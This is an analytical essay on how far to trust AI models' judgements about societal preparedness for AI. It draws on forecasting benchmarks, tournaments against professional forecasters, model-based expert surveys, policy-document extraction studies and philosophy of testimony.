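The best argument for listening to models is that they can read far more than any person and that some AI systems now have good forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system interpreted Amharic election results from Ethiopia's election board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. The forecaster estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

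The best-known record comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half come from data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual. The other half come from prediction platforms and include questions about one-off events, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In October 2025 the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

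By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the remaining differences between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind could be due to chance (one-sided p-values from 0.14 to 0.41). The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without working in teams.

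In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. However, the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

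A stricter comparison gives teams of AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots, most of them entered by outside developers, answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The organisers compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

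| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a journalist who polls as many models as possible may get a worse answer than one who picks a few with good records.

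Most of these systems are also very different from a chatbot that gets a one-line question. Even Metaculus's own fairly simple bots receive the exact resolution criteria, a news summary and today's date, and write out a scenario for each outcome before giving a probability. Only one of them reached the top 20 in the spring. A columnist who asks a chatbot whether society is prepared can't assume that its answer is as reliable as the winning bots' forecasts.

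### What a forecast adds to a known price

On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench gives models the current market forecast in the prompt for questions from prediction platforms. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the market's at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the market's exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by repeating the market price given in the prompt. On the benchmark's scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system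 and the superforecasters came closest, scoring about five points more than copying would.

The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule depends on what the listener already knows. A forecast copied from the market price can be good evidence for someone who hasn't seen the price, but its ratio is 1 for someone who has. The poor scores don't prove that the other forecasts add nothing, since combining a model's forecast with the price might still beat the price alone. But most entrants would have scored better by submitting the price unchanged.

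Likewise, a reader might learn a good deal about preparedness from a model that condenses articles on AI regulation, but will learn little if they have already followed that debate.

### Models in place of an expert survey

Sometimes a researcher wants to measure published opinion itself. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began mass layoffs at federal agencies. Political scientists wanted to know whether agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to have layoffs, but experts surveyed afterwards would already know which agencies had lost staff. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, therefore questioned three open models released before the layoffs began.

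Wu paired 123 agencies in every possible way, which made 7,503 pairs, and asked each model three times which agency in a pair people perceived as more liberal. A standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, then gave each agency a score λ such that

log[P(i chosen over j) / P(j chosen over i)] = λ_i − λ_j

If one agency scores 1 point higher than another, the model should pick the higher-scoring agency about 73% of the time. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. They also predicted which agencies had layoffs, after controlling for budget and staff numbers.

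This is good evidence that models can recover an expert ranking, although the earlier scores had been public for years and may have been in the training text. Wu then used the largest model to rank agencies by how much people see them as producing or spreading knowledge. This ranking also predicted layoffs, but Wu acknowledges that there is no survey to check it against.

Wu proposes two conditions for using models in this way. There must be a good theoretical reason to think the quality being measured matters, and researchers must be unable to survey experts now, though they could have before the event. Preparedness for AI does not meet the second condition, because researchers can still survey experts about it. After an AI disaster, though, an older model might help reconstruct how prepared people had thought their country was.

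Accurately reproducing expert opinion would still be a measure of reputation. A model that did so in October 2019 would presumably have ranked the United States and Britain near the top for pandemic preparedness, as the Global Health Security Index did. A country's ability to cope with a disaster doesn't consist of what people think of it, unlike an agency's liberal reputation, for which text about the agency is direct evidence.

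### From forecasting skill to a verdict

A good forecasting record may not justify trust in a model's judgment that society is unprepared, because there is no outcome to score that judgment against. Supporters of AI forecasting can reply that juries and doctors also apply skills learned from cases with feedback to cases without it, and that a model could forecast the parts of the question that can be resolved, such as whether a law will be in force by a certain date.

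The reply holds only as far as forecasting skill carries over, and there are reasons to doubt that it fully does. Preparedness concerns what would happen if some event occurred, so forecasting it means answering a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AIs did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts expected gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether current systems beat an average smart person.

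A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a government. Suppose a model correctly predicts that countries with rehearsed emergency plans will lose less in an AI-assisted attack. Rich countries may rehearse more and also have better power grids, in which case the rehearsals might do nothing. To decide whether to pay for rehearsals, a government needs to know their effect. The institute is studying this kind of question with Freeciv, a strategy game. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which is impossible with a real country.

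The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall. Their short-term records therefore give no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about catastrophes later in the century. A similar short-term record would likewise give no reason to prefer a model's forecasts of those catastrophes to either group's.

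AI seems to be unusually hard to forecast, even on shorter-term questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard these misses as a single run of bad luck, since advances in AI tend to come together. Another explanation is that forecasters rely too much on the past. The instructions for Metaculus's bots include a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for forecasting car deliveries, but it could make a model expect dangerous systems too late and so overrate how prepared society will be when they arrive.

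Another objection is that "prepared" contains a value judgement, which no forecasting record can support. The person asking can largely avoid this problem by putting the standard in the question, for example by asking how likely it is that a power cut after an AI-assisted attack would last less than 72 hours.

Writing such questions takes skill, and it is unclear how well models do it. Good Judgment wrote in April 2026 that in its trials, AI wrote ambiguous criteria and assumed the existence of data that did not exist. The co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says in The Straits Times' October article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions. Both companies sell forecasts, so neither is neutral.

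Critics also point out that a model's knowledge stops at a certain date. Web access mostly solves this problem, and the successful forecasting systems all seem to depend on having it. But a search for "is society prepared for AI" will turn up opinion columns more easily than a regulator's staffing figures. Telling the Future mentions that AI systems can't always read web pages that people can. A model with web access may therefore have newer opinions without having better facts.

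The remaining objection is that the model only repeats what others have published. Most human experts haven't inspected the power grid themselves either, and a good summary of a large literature is valuable, but the summary can be no better than the literature. If most published writing on preparedness consists of warnings and promises, the model's wider reading mainly adds more of them.

### Asking for facts instead

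Existing documents answer many parts of the preparedness question. A pollster could give a model a country's AI law and ask which agency can order the withdrawal of an AI system, how quickly, and which section says so. Anyone can then check the answer against the text without having to trust the model.

Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, tested this kind of work on a real survey of science and innovation policy run by the European Commission and the OECD. National experts describe each policy, choose labels for its instruments (such as grants or regulation), target groups and themes, and cite web pages about it. The researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same fields using only the text of those pages. A second copy of GPT-4o checked whether the text supported each answer. The trial covered 845 policies in six countries and cost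 about €447.

The headline result is 84–95% agreement between GPT-4o and the experts. This is the share of policies for which they had at least one label in common, which is a lenient test, especially since GPT-4o used more labels:

| | Labels from experts | Labels from GPT-4o | At least one in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy instruments | 1,281 | 2,336 | 85% |
| Target groups | 3,828 | 4,727 | 95% |
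| Themes | 1,895 | 3,013 | 84% |

The 95% match on target groups is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts chose between four and five groups per policy from a list of 33, and GPT-4o chose between five and six, so random picks would have at least one group in common about half the time. For instruments and themes, both chose fewer labels and random picks would match in only about one case in seven, so the 84% and 85% are much better evidence that GPT-4o understood the texts.

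GPT-4o also assigned at least 1,055 instrument labels that the experts had not. Some may be mistakes and others may be labels the experts missed, but Cole and colleagues had no complete set of correct answers to check them against. The best of the models they trained on GPT-4o's labels reproduced those labels almost perfectly, which shows that the labels were consistent but doesn't show that they were correct.

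Agreement depended heavily on how clear the label was. It was highest for labels such as "Public research institutes" and tax relief for companies that invest in research, and lowest for vague ones such as "Public research debates". When GPT-4o described a policy's objectives in its own words, a further GPT-4o check found no overlap with the expert's description in about 36% of cases. The model often listed steps for carrying out the policy, while the experts wrote about its broader aims. "Prepared" is vaguer than any label in that survey, so a model asked whether society is prepared will probably agree with experts less often than one asked about tax relief.

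Published sources are also incomplete. Depending on the country, between 25% and 47% of the policies had no web link or too little text to analyse. Even a model that extracts everything correctly produces only an inventory, which can be a poor guide to performance. In the pandemic, rehearsing response plans was barely related to how many people died.

### Trusting the speaker or weighing the reasons

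Philosophers who study testimony ask when someone may believe something just because another person said it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people should trust witnesses only as far as experience has shown such witnesses to be reliable. Thomas Reid disagreed. He thought humans naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that nobody could learn much without starting from trust.

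On Hume's view, trust in testimony depends on the speaker's record, so a listener may trust a good AI system about next month's oil price but not about preparedness, where it has no record. Reid bases trust on a speaker's natural honesty, but a model's tendency to give true answers comes from training, and on contested questions developers may train it to be balanced or agreeable instead. The contemporary philosopher Richard Moran adds that telling someone something means taking responsibility for its truth. A chatbot loses nothing if its answer that society is unprepared turns out to be wrong, whereas a company that sells forecasts can at least lose customers.

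None of this matters much when the listener can judge the reasons directly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from FutureSearch, another forecasting company. The blogger asked FutureSearch's system whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States by 2040. The system put the chance at 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that a product was at least five years away under the project's own plan, and that the country doesn't routinely track colds.

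A reader can check all of these claims. The first two are reasons to think that colds will remain common. The missing data are a reason to think only that nobody could prove a fall, so someone who cares just about how many people get ill might raise the estimate a little. A reader who saw "7%" without the reasons would not know to make this adjustment. But the reasons don't lead to an exact number, so the reader still has to trust the system's judgement to accept 7% rather than 12%.

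A model's reasons can therefore be useful even if its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that calls every society unprepared might still mention that the regulator needs ten days to get a court order. If that is true, it is evidence no matter who says it. But a model can find true reasons for almost any conclusion, so a reader should also ask for the best reasons on the other side. According to Hindustan Times, explaining a forecast helps persuade decision-makers to take it seriously, but a bad forecast can also come with a persuasive explanation.

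### When models learn from models

Publishing models' answers can influence the answers of later models. If a poll reports that models answer that society is unprepared, and columnists repeat the result, their columns can become training text or search results for the next models. Those models' answers may then seem to confirm the poll, even though the poll may have influenced them.

Missing such a loop can lead to a large error. Suppose a model's answer has a likelihood ratio of 6, and three articles repeat it without naming the source. A reader who takes the articles for independent findings will multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Starting from even odds, the reader will end up more than 99% sure, although the evidence supports only 86%.

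There is reasonable evidence for some steps in this loop. People use model forecasts. One of Mantic's human forecasters told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI like another professional who helps him improve his predictions, and The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government. Mantic's co-founder thinks AI forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on markets because customers trade on them, though he has an interest in saying so and gave no measurements. Market prices can also influence forecasts. GPT-4.5 copied them when ForecastBench supplied them. Dominus notes that the superforecasters saw the prices too, and that one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. If AI systems help set prices that other AI systems then copy, their agreement is partly circular.

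There is much less evidence for the whole loop, in which published model opinions change what later models say about society. Cole and colleagues warn of "model collapse", the deterioration that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on other models' output. But they cite it as a risk for future surveys and didn't test it, and a loss of quality is different from the spread of an opinion.

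Researchers could test for the loop by asking the same question of models trained before and after a widely reported poll, such as Kauk's, which found that models put the risk of extinction at 10%. They would also need to ask about a danger that no such poll had covered, because newer models may change their answers for other reasons. If the later models moved towards the published figure only on the polled question, the poll would be a likely cause.

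Published opinions can also change the society they describe. Senator Sanders wanted Claude's warnings to "wake us up". If a government responded to such warnings by hiring inspectors and rehearsing for attacks, society might be prepared two years later. A model's earlier "No" would then look wrong, even though it had been useful and correct at the time.
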